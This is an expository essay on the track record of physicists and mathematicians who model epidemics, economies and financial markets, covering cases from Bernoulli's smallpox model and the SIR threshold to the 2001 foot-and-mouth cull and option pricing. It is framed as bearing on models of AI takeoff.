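# Physicists and mathematical modelers in epidemiology, economics and finance: their record, and what it suggests about models of AI takeoff

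## What outside modelers bring, and how their record can be judged

Physicists and mathematicians have built models of human affairs for almost three centuries. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli introduced utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Adolphe Quetelet, a student of the mathematician Joseph Fourier, coined the term "social physics" in 1835, and Irving Fisher, one of the founders of neoclassical economics, studied under the physicist Willard Gibbs. Farmer, Shubik and Smith (2005), in *Is Economics the Next Physical Science?*, tell this history as part of a case for letting physicists back into economics. Others with the same training went into epidemiology, demography and finance, where some founded new fields and others missed what every specialist knew. More recently, people from outside growth economics and machine learning have built many of the quantitative models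 of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Their work again raises the question of when skill at building models carries over to a subject the modeler does not know.

An outside modeler is someone who models a subject without having trained in it or worked on it for long. Outside modelers usually don't know the domain mechanisms, meaning the causes that specialists know to drive outcomes in their field. In demography, for example, these include people's choices about how many children to have. Outside modelers bring technique and an interest in different questions. Farmer and colleagues concede that economists typically know more statistics than physicists do, but say the two groups have different aims. A typical paper in financial economics might compare the New York exchange with NASDAQ, whereas a physicist looks in the same trades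 for what all markets have in common.

Outside modelers enter a field in roughly three ways. Some publish from afar, in the journals and by the standards of their home field. Much of econophysics, the study of economic questions by physicists, has developed this way, with its own journals and doctorates from physics departments. Others work with specialists, who can then object before publication. Still others stay, learn the literature, and after some years stop being outsiders, as Fisher did. The route affects how their record should be judged. When someone with a physics degree does good work after fifteen years in ecology, that is weak evidence that physics transfers to other fields and rather stronger evidence that physicists can learn ecology.

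Some statistical evidence exists on researchers who switch fields, but it concerns their careers, not whether their models were right. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants who changed discipline on the way into a PhD. They faced a penalty in admissions, though a letter from a recommender who publishes in the target field seemed to remove about three quarters of it. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to achieve exceptional impact. Established scientists seem to face a similar "pivot penalty": their work has less impact the further it is from what they did before. A reviewer for The Unjournal (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, praised the data behind that finding but thought the analysis neglected the benefits of pivoting and that changing journal preferences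 might explain some of the pattern. Citations also measure how work is received, so an outsider who was right but ignored would count as a failure in such data.

### Epistemic trespassing

The skeptical case against outside modelers is that they engage in "epistemic trespassing." Ballantyne (2019), in a paper of that title, uses the term for experts in one field who pass judgment on questions in another where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist who promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and colds, although medical studies did not find the effects he claimed. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a person can have one without the other. Many questions also need the resources of several fields. Geologists, paleontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all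 work on what killed the dinosaurs, so each of them is partly a trespasser on that question. The course of an epidemic and the speed of AI progress are also questions that need several fields.

A modeler's natural defense is that the skills transfer. Ballantyne doubts that trespassers can usually know this about themselves, and he leans on psychological experiments. In one of them, boys shot BB guns at a target under water. Those who had first learned how light bends at the surface adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, which is transfer, but to an almost identical task. In another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. Skills can also transfer too eagerly. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, roughly three quarters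 answered with a number. (Modelers who fit a curve to whatever series is at hand are open to much the same charge.)

Outsiders' success in their own field is poor evidence that they will do well in a new one, because they have no track record there and, in the experiments, small changes of setting were enough to prevent skills from transferring. Ballantyne allows an exception for experts who know that the two problems share a "deep" structure. He also accepts investigating a question in another field without holding a confident opinion on it, and making conditional claims of the form "if the specialists are right about this, then that follows". Much modeling could qualify as conditional claims of this kind, provided that the condition is still stated when newspapers report the result.

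Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that trespassers have the relevant skills more often than most philosophers have recognized. This seems right for modeling, since the rules for solving a differential equation are the same in epidemiology as in physics. But they think a trespasser also needs to know how and to whom to defer, and to take specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asked who gets to draw the boundaries. That is a fair worry, because a field can be wrong about what bears on its own questions. Ballantyne accepts that an outsider may dismiss astrology, but he warns that it is much easier to call another field degenerate than to be right about it.

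### Why the same equations turn up in different fields

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives the most usable account of how a modeler can know that two problems share a deep structure. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, treats an equation as a template that follows from a set of construction assumptions and has no empirical content of its own. A modeler is justified in using the equation in a new field if those assumptions hold there, whether or not the new system resembles the old one.

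One of his examples is the pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra reached by different routes. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the upper Adriatic toward the end of the First World War, when the war had curtailed fishing. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, the equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a - by)\,x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (-c + kx)\,y$$

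Left alone, prey multiply at a constant rate a and predators die off at a constant rate c. Each predator lowers the prey's growth rate by b, and each prey animal raises the predators' growth rate by k. The two populations cycle because plentiful prey feed more predators, which eat the prey down and then starve. Over a full cycle, prey average c/k and predators average a/b. Fishing kills both, so it lowers a and raises c. When fishing stops, a rises and c falls, which means more predators and fewer prey on average, the pattern Volterra set out to explain.

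In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin published equations for an economy with the same form as Volterra's predator-prey equations, with the employment rate replacing the prey and labor's share of national income replacing the predators. High employment pushes wages up, higher wages cut profits and investment, employment falls, and the pressure on wages eases. Goodwin wrote about the analogy with Volterra, but he derived his equations from assumptions about the economy, and their coefficients depend on other economic variables. An economist who doubts the model can therefore dispute what it assumes about investment without having to debate the analogy with predators and prey.

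Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023) argue in *Model templates* that mathematics alone cannot explain why scientists choose one template over another. In their view, a template combines a mathematical structure with general concepts that suggest where to apply it, and the two move between fields together. Physicists devised one such template for spin glasses, magnetic alloys whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, so that the material has a very large number of low-energy states. When the template was applied in neuroscience, each of those states represented a stored memory, and the vocabulary of phase transitions came with the equations. This is a convincing description of how scientists work. It also reveals a risk, because the concepts bring expectations that a modeler may not notice clearly enough to test.

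Yee (2021), in *Econophysics*, concludes that economists can often justify borrowing the mathematics of physics but not its mechanisms. Random matrix theory, which physicists developed for atomic nuclei, helps to estimate how much of the measured correlation between share prices is noise. It can be used without assuming anything about what traders are like, but modeling trade as collisions between gas molecules requires such assumptions. Molecules conserve energy when they collide, while production in an industrial economy adds to total income. The economist Mauro Gallegati and three colleagues made this objection in 2006, and Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*, count it among the main criticisms of econophysics.

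### Power laws, tail exponents and universality

The most popular import has been the power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For the sizes of events, it usually means that, among large events, the probability of exceeding size x is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. If α = 2, events above twice a given size are a quarter as common as events above that size, whether it is ten or ten million. With a bell curve, by contrast, going from two standard deviations above the mean to four makes an event about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer. Vilfredo Pareto found a power law in high incomes in 1897, and Benoit Mandelbrot found one in cotton prices in 1963.

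The power α is the tail exponent. It sets how fast the probability of extreme values falls, and a smaller exponent means more extremes. Suppose that one event in 100 exceeds size 10. With an exponent of 3, one in 100,000 exceeds size 100. With an exponent of 1.5 it is about one in 3,200. Below 2 the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation computed from data tends to grow as more data come in and never settles. (One trap when comparing figures: network scientists usually quote the exponent for having exactly x links, not more than x, and that number is larger by one.)

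A power law alone is weak evidence about its cause, because several processes generate one. One is preferential attachment, in which papers gain new citations in proportion to those they already have. Humphreys notes that a direct test on over a million citations in *Physical Review* confirmed this rule for papers with up to a hundred citations. Many people who apply this model elsewhere never run such a test.

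Physicists tend to hope for universality, which is stronger than a shared formula. It is the claim that a large-scale regularity does not depend on the small-scale details of the system, and it holds strikingly well in one area of physics. As a fluid approaches its critical point, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, the difference in density between them shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance to the critical temperature. The magnetization of certain magnets vanishes with the same power. When that distance falls eightfold, both quantities fall by about half, although a fluid and a magnet have hardly anything else in common. A very simplified model of a magnet is enough to calculate the exponent, if only the exponent is needed.

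Cosma Shalizi, a statistician with a doctorate in statistical physics, blames this experience for much of what went wrong when physicists turned to economics. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), he says he thinks it teaches students that details don't matter. His example is the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and whoever is in the minority wins. Each simulated player chooses by consulting a table of recent outcomes. Physicists wrote an immense literature on the game and applied the results to financial markets, although experiments showed that people in competitive situations choose in a completely different way. The difference would have been harmless if someone had shown that all plausible models of human choice fall in the same universality class, and if only behavior near a critical point mattered. But nobody had shown that the models share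 a universality class, and behavior away from critical points matters too.

Some regularities in human behavior can be predicted without knowing the details. Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out in 1812 that the number of letters in the Paris dead-letter office was predictable. Suppose that each of a million letters a year has a one in a thousand chance of an undeliverable address, independently of the others. About 1,000 will then end up in the office, and in nineteen years out of twenty the count will be within about 62 of that. This calculation requires no knowledge of the letter writers, but it does require the errors to be independent. If the city renumbers a district, thousands of letters go astray together and the calculation no longer holds.

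So universality applies to people only if their differences cancel out or they influence one another in a way whose large-scale result is already established. Their rules of behavior must also stay the same, but people think, plan and act on their plans, which Farmer and colleagues call the most fundamental difference between an economy and a physical system. Walstad's letter in reply, *On the merits of mathematical models* (2006), gives the sharpest example. When prices follow a predictable pattern, people can profit by trading on it, and their trading erases the pattern. Jhun and colleagues defend a more modest position on stock-market crashes. They grant that crashes are not a universality class in the physicist's strict sense, but argue that crashes share enough features to point toward a common mechanism among traders.

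### Four tests, and what to compare with

Whether an outside modeler succeeded depends on what one counts. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Did the forecast come true out of sample, on data that the modeler had not used to build the model?
2. Did the regularity survive better data?
3. Did specialists adopt the idea?
4. Did it help anyone to make a better decision?

The out-of-sample test comes first because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any past data. Better data matter most for power laws. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and Shalizi complains of researchers who claim to have found one because part of their plot looks straightish. Other distributions with many extreme values also look nearly straight over a limited range. Knuuttila and Loettgers add that scientists rarely see the whole of a network, and that the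 part they see may have a different distribution from the whole.

Adoption is the weakest of the four taken alone, because specialists can ignore a good idea for decades or adopt a bad one. Usefulness can also conflict with accuracy. For example, an epidemic forecast may turn out wrong because it frightened people into staying at home.

Famous cases are also a badly biased sample. Suppose that of 1,000 outsiders who publish in some field, ten find something lasting, ten fail in public, and nobody reads the other 980. People will then remember as many successes as failures, even though only 1% of the outsiders succeeded. Both critics and admirers of outsiders can always find a famous case to cite, such as Pauling for the critics.

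An outsider's error rate is informative only when compared with the specialists' error rate on the same question at the same time. Specialists have also been wrong. Much of mainstream economics assumes that people are selfish and calculate perfectly. Shalizi points out in the same essay that experiments have amply contradicted this assumption, though he thinks the approximation is tolerable where decisions are simple. In 1929 Irving Fisher, by then among the most eminent economists in America, predicted that the stock market would not crash. He had started out as a student of Gibbs, but he had been an economist for more than thirty years, so his mistake counts as a specialist's.

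## 1760 to 2001: epidemic theory built by physicians, chemists and physicists

People who crossed fields built most of modern epidemic theory, but nearly all of them already knew something about disease. Daniel Bernoulli, whom physicists know for his work on fluids, had a degree in medicine and taught anatomy and physiology at Basel before he also became professor of physics there in 1750. In 1760 he tried to calculate how much longer people would live if smallpox disappeared. Europeans were then arguing about inoculation, in which a doctor put material from a smallpox case into a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a mild infection and lifelong immunity, but it killed some people.

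Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, reconstruct his method. Bernoulli assumed that people who had not yet had smallpox caught it at a rate of one in eight per year, that one in eight cases died, and that survivors were immune for life. Let x be the share of living people of age a who have never had smallpox, λ the rate of infection and c the share of cases that die. Then

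$$\frac{dx}{da} = -\lambda x\,(1 - c\,x)$$

The term cx appears because x is a share of the living, and smallpox deaths reduce their number too. Deaths from other causes cancel out because Bernoulli assumed that they occur at the same rate in both groups. He could therefore use an existing life table to calculate how many people would be alive at each age without smallpox. In old age, when nearly everyone has had the disease and it has killed one in eight, that number is 8/7 of the actual number. Using Edmond Halley's table for Breslau, he calculated that eliminating smallpox would raise life expectancy at birth from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

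The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the paper within months. Dietz and Heesterbeek consider many of his criticisms unreasonable, but d'Alembert also found a method that works for any cause of death, not only infections that leave people immune. Bernoulli never learned of the method because he was so annoyed that he resolved to read nothing more by d'Alembert.

Bernoulli's model does not represent transmission. It treats the risk of catching smallpox as fixed, so inoculating half of Paris in the model would not protect the other half. In reality, immune people stop passing the disease on, and Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could no longer persist if about 80% of children were immunized at birth. Bernoulli lacked what epidemiologists now call the basic reproduction number, or R0, which is the average number of people one patient would infect if everyone were susceptible.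 It can be calculated from his estimate that about 15% of people alive had not had smallpox. While a disease is neither spreading nor receding, each case causes one new case on average. If only 15% of the people a patient meets can catch it, R0 is 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

Ronald Ross, a physician in the Indian Medical Service, showed in the 1890s that mosquitoes carry malaria. He then had to persuade officials to pay for killing mosquitoes, although nobody could hope to kill them all. His equations, in which the risk of infection depends on how much infection there already is, showed that this wasn't necessary. The number of mosquitoes that bite a patient and go on to bite others is proportional to the number of mosquitoes per person, so if one case leads to three new ones, reducing the mosquitoes by a little more than two thirds is enough for malaria to die out. Ross knew how malaria spreads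 better than anyone alive, and he taught himself the mathematics he needed. For his later and more general papers he worked with a mathematician, Hilda Hudson.

### The SIR model and its threshold

*A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, cites earlier work on the same problem by Ross and Hudson. Kermack was a chemist, and McKendrick was a physician who had served in India and published on the mathematics of malaria in 1912. They worked at the laboratory of the Royal College of Physicians in Edinburgh. They wanted to know why epidemics end while many people have still not caught the disease. The usual explanations were that everyone susceptible had already caught it or that the microbe had grown weaker.

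The best-known case in their paper is now called the SIR model, because it moves people from susceptible to infected to removed (by recovery or death). Let s, i and r be the shares of the population in each state. Each infected person would infect others at a rate β if everyone were susceptible, and infected people recover or die at a rate γ:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

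New infections are proportional to s times i, just as a chemist expects the speed of a reaction to depend on the product of two concentrations. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, so R0 = β/γ, and the middle equation becomes

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \gamma i\,(R_0 s - 1)$$

The number of infected people grows only while s is above 1/R0. An epidemic therefore declines once s falls below that level, even if many people are still susceptible and the microbe has not changed. If R0 is below 1, the number of infected people never grows, so R0 = 1 is the epidemic threshold. Kermack and McKendrick counted people per unit of area, so their threshold is a population density below which no epidemic can start.

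The model also gives the share p of the population that catches the disease before the epidemic ends. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dr = −R0 s, so if almost everyone is susceptible at the start, s falls as $e^{-R_0 r}$. At the end nobody is infected, so r = p and s = 1 − p. This gives the final-size relation:

$$1 - p = e^{-R_0 p}$$

If R0 = 2, the threshold for s is one half, so the infection cannot grow if half the population is already immune when the first case arrives. But if nobody is immune and nobody acts to stop the infection, the equation gives p of about 0.80. This is more than one half because the epidemic is at its peak when the susceptible share falls to one half, with about 15% of the population infected. From then on, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, but there are so many of them that a further 30% of the population catches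 the disease before it dies out.

Kermack and McKendrick also found a simpler rule for populations only slightly above the threshold, where the epidemic is about twice the excess of the population over the threshold. With R0 = 1.1, the excess is 9% of the population, so the rule gives an epidemic of 18%, close to the 17.6% from the exact relation. The rule can't be used with R0 = 2, where it gives 100%.

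They also proved that the final-size relation holds however infectiousness varies during an illness, because only its total over the whole illness matters. A modeler can therefore get the final size right without knowing on which day patients are most infectious. Physicists hope that such details cancel out, and here the proof shows that they do. But the proof assumes that everyone is equally susceptible and equally likely to meet everyone else, and differences in susceptibility or contact do affect the final size.

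### The Bombay plague

Kermack and McKendrick compared their theory with one real epidemic, the plague in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. For a small epidemic the equations give a bell-shaped curve, and they drew

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 890\,\operatorname{sech}^2(0.2t - 3.4)$$

where r is now a number of people and t is in weeks. The curve peaks at 890 deaths a week in week 17, and it follows the reported deaths fairly well.

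Kermack and McKendrick did not claim much for their fit to the Bombay plague epidemic. Plague is mainly a disease of rats that fleas pass on to people, and the two wrote that they were treating the human epidemic as a reflection of the one in rats. They listed five assumptions about the rats and fleas, said that none was strictly true, and warned readers not to deduce the values of the constants from the fit. Many later readers were less careful. Bacaër (2012) writes in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay* that the chart is the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology.

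Bacaër found that a model with constant rates of infection and removal matches the data only with quite unrealistic parameter values. Reports from the time show that plague returned to Bombay in a regular seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. The 1906 epidemic ended because the season changed, not because too few susceptible people were left. Bacaër built a replacement model that includes rats, fleas and seasons.

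Three adjustable numbers set the curve's height, width and date, so a modeler can match almost any outbreak that rises and falls once, and the fit was close to worthless as evidence. The other years would have been a better test, since a shortage of susceptibles doesn't explain why plague peaked in the same season each time. The theory survived because its threshold follows from the assumptions, not the fit, and is a good guide where those assumptions roughly hold, as they do for measles in a crowded school. Later papers in the series, which MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* summarizes, added births and immigration and turned to experimental epidemics in mice, where researchers controlled how many animals entered the cages.

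### May, Anderson and the variance in partner numbers

Few people used these equations for the next half century. MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model* credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with reviving them in 1979. May had trained as a theoretical physicist and been a professor of physics in Sydney before he moved into ecology in the early 1970s. By 1979 he had studied animal populations for most of a decade. Anderson was a parasitologist who knew how infections behave in their hosts and what data existed on them.

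Their joint work relied heavily on records that health services already kept, such as reported cases and blood surveys of the ages at which people acquired antibodies. Researchers can use such data to estimate R0 without observing any transmissions. In 1975 Klaus Dietz derived the formula R0 = 1 + L/A, which holds under simple assumptions, where L is life expectancy and A is the average age at infection. If children catch measles at five on average and people live to 70, R0 is 15. Stopping measles then requires 14 people in 15, or about 93%, to be immune.

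The partnership's most elegant result concerns HIV. In the 1980s nobody had good data on how often people changed sexual partners, and it was natural to plug the average into the formula for R0. In 1987 May and Anderson showed that the average is the wrong number. Write R0 = βcD, where β is now the chance of transmission in one partnership, D is how long a person stays infectious, and c is the effective rate of partner change. If m is the mean number of new partners a year and σ² is the variance, then

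$$c = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Someone with ten times as many partners is ten times as likely to catch the virus and, once infected, exposes ten times as many people. Because the number of partners counts twice, c is the mean of the squared partner numbers divided by the mean number of partners, which is equivalent to the formula above.

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 90 have one new partner a year and ten have 20. The mean is 2.9 and the variance is about 32.5, so c = 2.9 + 32.5/2.9, or about 14. If the chance of transmission is one in 20 per partnership and people stay infectious for five years, R0 is about 3.5 and the epidemic spreads. Using the mean instead of c would give an R0 of about 0.7 and wrongly predict that the epidemic would die out. If only the ten most active people halved their number of partners, R0 would drop to about 1.4.

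This result required very little physics. It did require a mathematician to notice that a variance belonged in the equation and someone close to the subject to know that partner numbers vary enormously. It also told health workers what to measure and whom to reach first. The formula assumes that people choose partners without regard to how active those partners are, beyond the fact that active people are available more often. Where the most active people mainly choose one another, the infection takes off faster among them but may reach fewer of the rest. (In 2001 physicists applied the same arithmetic to networks in which the variance has no limit.)

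### The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic

In February 2001 veterinarians found foot-and-mouth disease in British pigs. Sheep sold at markets had already carried the virus around the country, as Thrusfield recounts in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*. The traditional response was to ban the movement of livestock, kill all susceptible animals on infected farms, and trace and kill any animals that had been in contact with them. In late March the government added the contiguous cull, which required killing all susceptible animals on farms next to an infected one within 48 hours. By the end of September the disease had reached 2,026 farms, and officials had pre-emptively culled the livestock on another 8,570. Estimates of the number of animals killed range from about six to ten million, partly because some include animals slaughtered for welfare reasons.

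The cull was based on mathematical models, and the most influential modeling team was at Imperial College London. It included Roy Anderson and Neil Ferguson. According to *The model crisis, or how to have critical promiscuity*, Ferguson had been "a young theoretical physicist" in Anderson's Oxford group when it modeled mad cow disease in the 1990s. By 2001 he had years of experience modeling epidemics in cattle, though he was an outsider to veterinary medicine.

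In *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain*, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson fitted a model to the first two months of the epidemic and used it to compare policies. They recommended slaughter on infected farms within 24 hours, followed by culling in a ring of 1.5 kilometers, as The Scientist reported in *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*. Animals can pass on the virus before they look ill, so some neighboring farms may already be infected when a farmer reports the disease. Killing the neighbors' animals removes those hidden infections. It also leaves fewer susceptible farms nearby, so each infected farm infects fewer others. *Wrong, but Useful* notes that early forecasts matched later case numbers impressively. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had been fitted to data from this particular outbreak.

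The veterinarian Alex Donaldson ran the Pirbright laboratory, Britain's center for research on the disease. He and his colleague Paul Kitching sat on King's advisory group, where he recalls that they often watched while four teams of modelers talked. Donaldson (2016), in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*, accepts the 24-hour rule for infected farms, for which there was good evidence from earlier outbreaks. He objects that the Imperial model ignored which species a farm kept, although cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The model also assumed that a whole herd was infected at once and gave off virus at the maximum rate until slaughter. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger to neighboring farms. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, called the models unvalidated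 and the episode "scientific opportunism."

The veterinarians also had an argument based on timing. On 21 March Anderson said on television that the epidemic was not under control and would not peak for many weeks. Later analysis put the national peak in new infections on or before that day. In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues conclude that traditional methods had controlled the spread a week before the contiguous cull began. If so, Anderson's forecast failed badly, though nobody could see the peak at the time because reports of disease lag behind infection.

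The cull could have saved farms even if the epidemic peaked before it began. Suppose that 100 farms are infected and that each infects 0.95 others on average. The epidemic is shrinking, but slowly, and 2,000 farms will have had the disease by the end. If culling four neighbors per infected farm cuts that average to 0.7, only about 333 farms get the disease, and the total lost, neighbors included, is about 1,670, which is fewer than without the cull. Now suppose that the average without the cull was 0.9. Then 1,000 farms would have been lost without it, and a cull that again cut the average to 0.7 would increase the loss by about 670. Whether the cull helped therefore depends on a difference that nobody could have measured reliably in March 2001. Accurate forecasts of total cases don't show whether it helped either, since a model can follow the curve correctly and still be wrong about what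 would have happened under another policy.

In October 2001 the Imperial team replied with a better model in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies*. They added species, the number of animals and the number of separate pieces of land in a farm, and found all of these central to the regional pattern. Ferguson told Scientific American, in *Aggressive Culling Could Have Saved More Animals from Foot and Mouth*, that the analysis clearly showed the need for rapid and complete contiguous culling. The veterinarians had been right that species mattered, but adding species did not change the modelers' recommendation.

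Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues gave the fullest reply in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (2009). They simulated the epidemic many times under different policies and counted every farm that lost its animals to disease control.

| Policy | Average farms lost | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|
| Actual epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
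| Contiguous cull aimed at the lowest-risk neighbors | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull of all contiguous farms | 9,223 | 195 |

On these figures, even a poorly targeted cull saved about 1,700 farms, but individual runs varied widely, and the ranges for all three simulated policies overlap. Contiguous culling saved many farms in simulated outbreaks that began in Cumbria or Devon, where livestock are dense, but increased losses by one or two farms in those that began in Surrey or Norfolk. Because the researchers estimated the model's parameters from the 2001 epidemic itself, the comparison is not an out-of-sample test of the policy. Several of the same researchers had checked the model farm by farm in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*. The model correctly identified only 5 to 15% of the farms that reported infection, but two runs of the model matched each other about as poorly,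 so most of that error may be chance.

Tildesley and colleagues concede that perhaps only a few percent of the farms culled pre-emptively had the virus. They also concede that the culls fell mostly on small sheep farms, although farms with many cattle were at higher risk. They estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. The modelers were not responsible for all of this, because from 26 April officials exempted some cattle and rare breeds from the contiguous cull, which probably made the targeting worse.

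The veterinarians' objections to the first model hold up well, and the modelers fixed the main problem within months. Whether the contiguous cull saved farms overall is still uncertain, because the evidence for it comes from simulations and the evidence against it is largely the date of the epidemic's peak. Donaldson quotes the Royal Society's inquiry, which judged it unsatisfactory to rely on models developed during an outbreak. The government had no other kind of model for its decision in March 2001, and experts in the same room could have told the modelers what was missing.

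## 1900 to 2009: random walks, option pricing and the models that failed in crises

Financial modelers get new prices to learn from every day, whereas the foot-and-mouth modelers of 2001 had a single outbreak. A bad financial model can also lose its users money within hours. Mathematicians and physicists have worked on financial prices since at least 1900, and they contributed to one of the most useful formulas in economics and to several expensive failures.

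In 1900 Louis Bachelier, a student of the mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré, defended a thesis on French bond prices at the Sorbonne. He assumed that the price changes at random in every interval, however short. The changes then follow a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of time, because ups and downs partly cancel. If a bond typically moves by 1 franc in a day, it typically moves by 10 francs in 100 days. Jules Regnault, a stockbroker's assistant, had already published this square-root rule in 1863. Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues date the birth of mathematical finance to the day of Bachelier's defense (*Louis Bachelier On the centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation*). Physicists later used the same random process, Brownian motion, to describe the movement of tiny particles struck by molecules.

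The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and its Worlds* that other mathematicians had little interest in the subject. Paul Lévy, the leading French probability theorist, commented privately, "Too much on finance!" Bachelier did not become a full professor until he was 57, and English-speaking researchers rediscovered his thesis only in the 1950s.

M. F. M. Osborne, an astronomer at the US Naval Research Laboratory, reached a similar result from the data and did not cite Bachelier. In *Brownian Motion in the Stock Market* (1959), he imagined handing a page of the *Wall Street Journal* to a statistician "trained perhaps in astronomy and totally unfamiliar with finance". The statistician plots the day's closing prices, notices a bump near $100, and discovers that preferred shares differ from common ones. He then looks at changes in the logarithm of the price, so that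 a move from $10 to $11 counts the same as one from $100 to $110. These changes roughly followed a bell curve, and their spread grew with the square root of time over intervals from one day to 12 years.

Using logarithms also fixed a flaw in Bachelier's model, which allowed prices to become negative. The economist Paul Samuelson made the same change independently, because shareholders have limited liability and a share therefore can't be worth less than zero.

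Osborne noticed slightly more extreme price changes than his model predicted, and partly attributed them to mixing calm stocks with volatile ones. Mandelbrot made such extremes his main subject four years later. Osborne was less careful about why share prices rise. If a $100 share is equally likely to halve or double, its average future price is $125, and Osborne calculated that this effect alone raises the expected price by almost 5% a year. He concluded that the long-run rise had nothing to do with inflation or the growth of companies' assets, and admitted that this might be "economic heresy". In his model, the whole market is as likely to halve as to double over any period, however long, but American share indexes have not behaved like that.

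### How economists and a mathematician reached the same formula

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, either on a set date or at any time up to it. A put option is the right to sell at the strike. In the 1960s several researchers used the random walk to value calls, but their methods all required quantities that they couldn't measure. Case Sprenkle, a graduate student in economics at Yale, calculated the average payoff, which depends on how fast investors expect the share to rise, and nobody can observe that. For a one-year call with a strike of $100 on a share that costs $100 and has a volatility of 20% (the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of its price), the average payoff is about $11 if investors expect 5% growth and about $14.70 if they expect 10%. Samuelson had the same problem, even with the help of Henry McKean, a leading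 mathematician of random processes.

The mathematician Edward Thorp came closest to finding the Black-Scholes formula before Black and Scholes. He had worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by counting cards, and then turned to options with Sheen Kassouf, who had a mathematics degree and a doctorate in economics. They sold overpriced options and bought some of the underlying shares, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. In 1967 Thorp began to use a formula in which the share grows at the riskless interest rate, the rate on a perfectly safe loan. It was identical to the Black-Scholes formula except for one discount factor. Thorp told MacKenzie that his use of the riskless rate was "guesswork not proof". To prove it, he would have had to assume that a fully hedged position earns only the riskless rate, and he was regularly earning far more.

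Fischer Black studied physics before writing a Harvard doctoral thesis on what was in effect artificial intelligence. In 1965 he joined a consulting firm, where Jack Treynor, one of the inventors of the Capital Asset Pricing Model, taught him finance. The model relates an asset's expected return to the part of its risk that investors can't remove by diversifying. Myron Scholes trained in finance at Chicago. Robert Merton left graduate work in applied mathematics at Caltech for economics at MIT, where he was Samuelson's assistant and taught himself the calculus of random processes.

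Two of the three, Black and Merton, came from outside economics, but they had worked in the field for years before they published in 1973. The decisive idea also came from economics: a riskless position can earn only the riskless interest rate. Thorp was a better mathematician than Black or Scholes and had far more experience trading options, but he did not use this idea.

### Why the expected return drops out

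Let the share price S have average growth μ and volatility σ. Over a short time dt it changes by

$$dS = \mu S\,dt + \sigma S\,dW$$

where dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. Let V(S, t) be the value of the option. A trader who owns one option sells ∂V/∂S shares short, meaning that she borrows them and sells them. If the option gains 64 cents when the share gains a dollar, she sells 0.64 of a share. Small moves in the share then cancel, and the change in her position is

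$$\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S^2 \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial S^2}\right)dt$$

The second term would vanish in ordinary calculus, which ignores the square of a small change. In a random walk, however, a typical move is proportional to the square root of dt, so its square is proportional to dt and counts. (Treynor had once left such a term out of a related equation, and he and Black had to put it back.)

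The random step has disappeared, and μ has disappeared with it. Since the position has no risk, it must earn the riskless rate r, or traders could make certain profits with borrowed money. Its value is V − S ∂V/∂S, so

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S^2 \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial S^2} + rS\frac{\partial V}{\partial S} - rV = 0$$

Under the Black-Scholes equation, two traders who disagree about whether a share will rise must still agree on the price of an option on it, because the share price already reflects any optimism.

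With τ for the time left until expiry, $x = \ln S + (r - \sigma^2/2)\tau$ and $u = e^{r\tau}V$, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \tau} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

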